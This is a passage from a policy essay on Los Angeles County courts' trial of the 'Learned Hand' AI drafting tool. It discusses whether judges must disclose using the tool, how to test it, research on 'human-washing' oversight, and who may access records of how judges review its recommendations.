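Litigants may never learn from a ruling that the judge used AI. The two courts' policies require disclosure only when AI has written the entire document, so a judge who adds one paragraph might have nothing to disclose. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) also reported that judges would not have to reveal whether they had used Learned Hand for a ruling. A litigant who knows that a judge used the tool can look for its typical errors. The best argument against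 requiring disclosure is that judges don't usually disclose which clerk wrote a first draft, but a clerk's mistakes affect one chambers, while a fault in shared software can affect every judge who uses it.

The contract also allows the tool to be used for motions to suppress evidence and for post-conviction relief. One judge told CalMatters that leaders of the court's criminal branch had discussed using it for petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences tainted by racial bias. The tool would write a tentative decision, and the judge feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Slayton and Klapper denied any plan to do this, although a court spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits it.

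Motions that judges have already decided are a good place to start testing, because a bad draft cannot harm anyone. Independent readers would have to prepare the reference answers, since the judge's earlier ruling may have been wrong. At $100 per hour of attorney time, the 282-hour second review described earlier would cost $28,200, or about 9% of the contract. Motions take longer to read than debt files, so the same money would cover fewer of them.

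Courts could share the work of testing AI models. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes a secure testing environment, controlled by the judiciary, where a court could try a model without relying on the vendor's own tests.

### Why public approval cannot show that review works

Experiments by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, strongly suggest that public confidence is poor evidence that a court's safeguards are adequate. The 7,651 participants generally considered an algorithm's decisions as fair as a human's once a person had reviewed its recommendation, even if that person did very little checking.

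If people approve of minimal review as much as careful review, a court can't use their approval to judge how careful its own review is. A court whose reviewers catch 20% of wrong recommendations could receive the same fairness ratings as one whose reviewers catch 60%, because the public sees that a judge signed the order but doesn't see the missed errors.

The result also creates a bad incentive. A court can gain most of the public approval by adding a signature, which takes almost no effort, while careful checking takes thousands of hours and may bring no further approval. Chen and colleagues use "human-washing" to describe the danger that nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* similarly reports strong evidence from the wider research that adding a person makes people more willing to adopt AI, but limited evidence that the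 person reduces its risks.

Fairness ratings still matter because people may want a human to take responsibility for a decision, even if that human is no more accurate than the software.

### Who may see records of a judge's checking?

Software can record which recommendation a judge saw, which sources she opened, how long she spent and what she changed. These records could help a court find weaknesses in its review, but they could also be used to pressure judges.

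The case for access to review records is strongest when nobody else can detect careless review. A debtor who never appeared in court cannot tell whether anyone read the file before the court ordered payment. In Mississippi and New Jersey, the judges explained their errors only after a senator wrote to them. A record showing that no one had opened any of the cited pages would have revealed the problem without relying on anyone's memory or candor.

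Judicial independence is the main argument against wide access to override records. A presiding judge who sees that a colleague rejects 30% of recommendations could press her to work faster or assign her less interesting cases. In places that elect judges, an opponent could use the same figure in a campaign advertisement. Bail judges in competitive elections were more likely to follow detention recommendations just before a vote, and publishing override records could increase the pressure on them to do so.

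The records are also easy to misread. A judge may not open a case because they already know it well or can read the quotation on the screen. Judges who know that their clicks are counted can open every link without reading any of them. Even a proper test is too imprecise to rank individuals when each person faces only 20 errors.

Unlike judges, research attorneys and clerks work under supervision, and a supervisor can check the quality of their work without interfering with a judge's decision. Since research attorneys do most of the screening in Los Angeles default cases, the court could monitor that work closely without tracking judges.

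For judges, a court could separate the records by purpose:

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| The judge | Her own complete record, including missed errors |
| The court's testing team | Records from all judges, with names removed |
| The public | Catch rates and false overrides for the whole court |
| The parties | Whether the court used a tool, which version, and what it recommended |
| The vendor | The tool's errors, but not how individual judges responded |

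Removing names gives judges little protection in a court of four, because they will recognise one another's cases, but small courts could pool their results. Access to the tool's recommendation is also open to dispute when it is a draft ruling, since judges normally keep drafts private. The objection is weaker for a list of legal requirements marked "satisfied", because a party could check the list against the file without learning anything about the judge's reasoning.

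There should be an exception for serious misconduct: if there is credible evidence that a judge signed rulings without reading them, the body that already handles judicial discipline should be able to obtain the full record. Court managers and the vendor would then not decide whether to open the record, and judges would know in advance when it could be opened.

The court also has to keep the records long enough to be useful. The EU minimum of six months would be too short for someone like Nimat Shahid, who came back to court 15 months after her divorce. An absent debtor could easily come back just as late, and by then the court might have deleted the record of how it checked the debtor's file.
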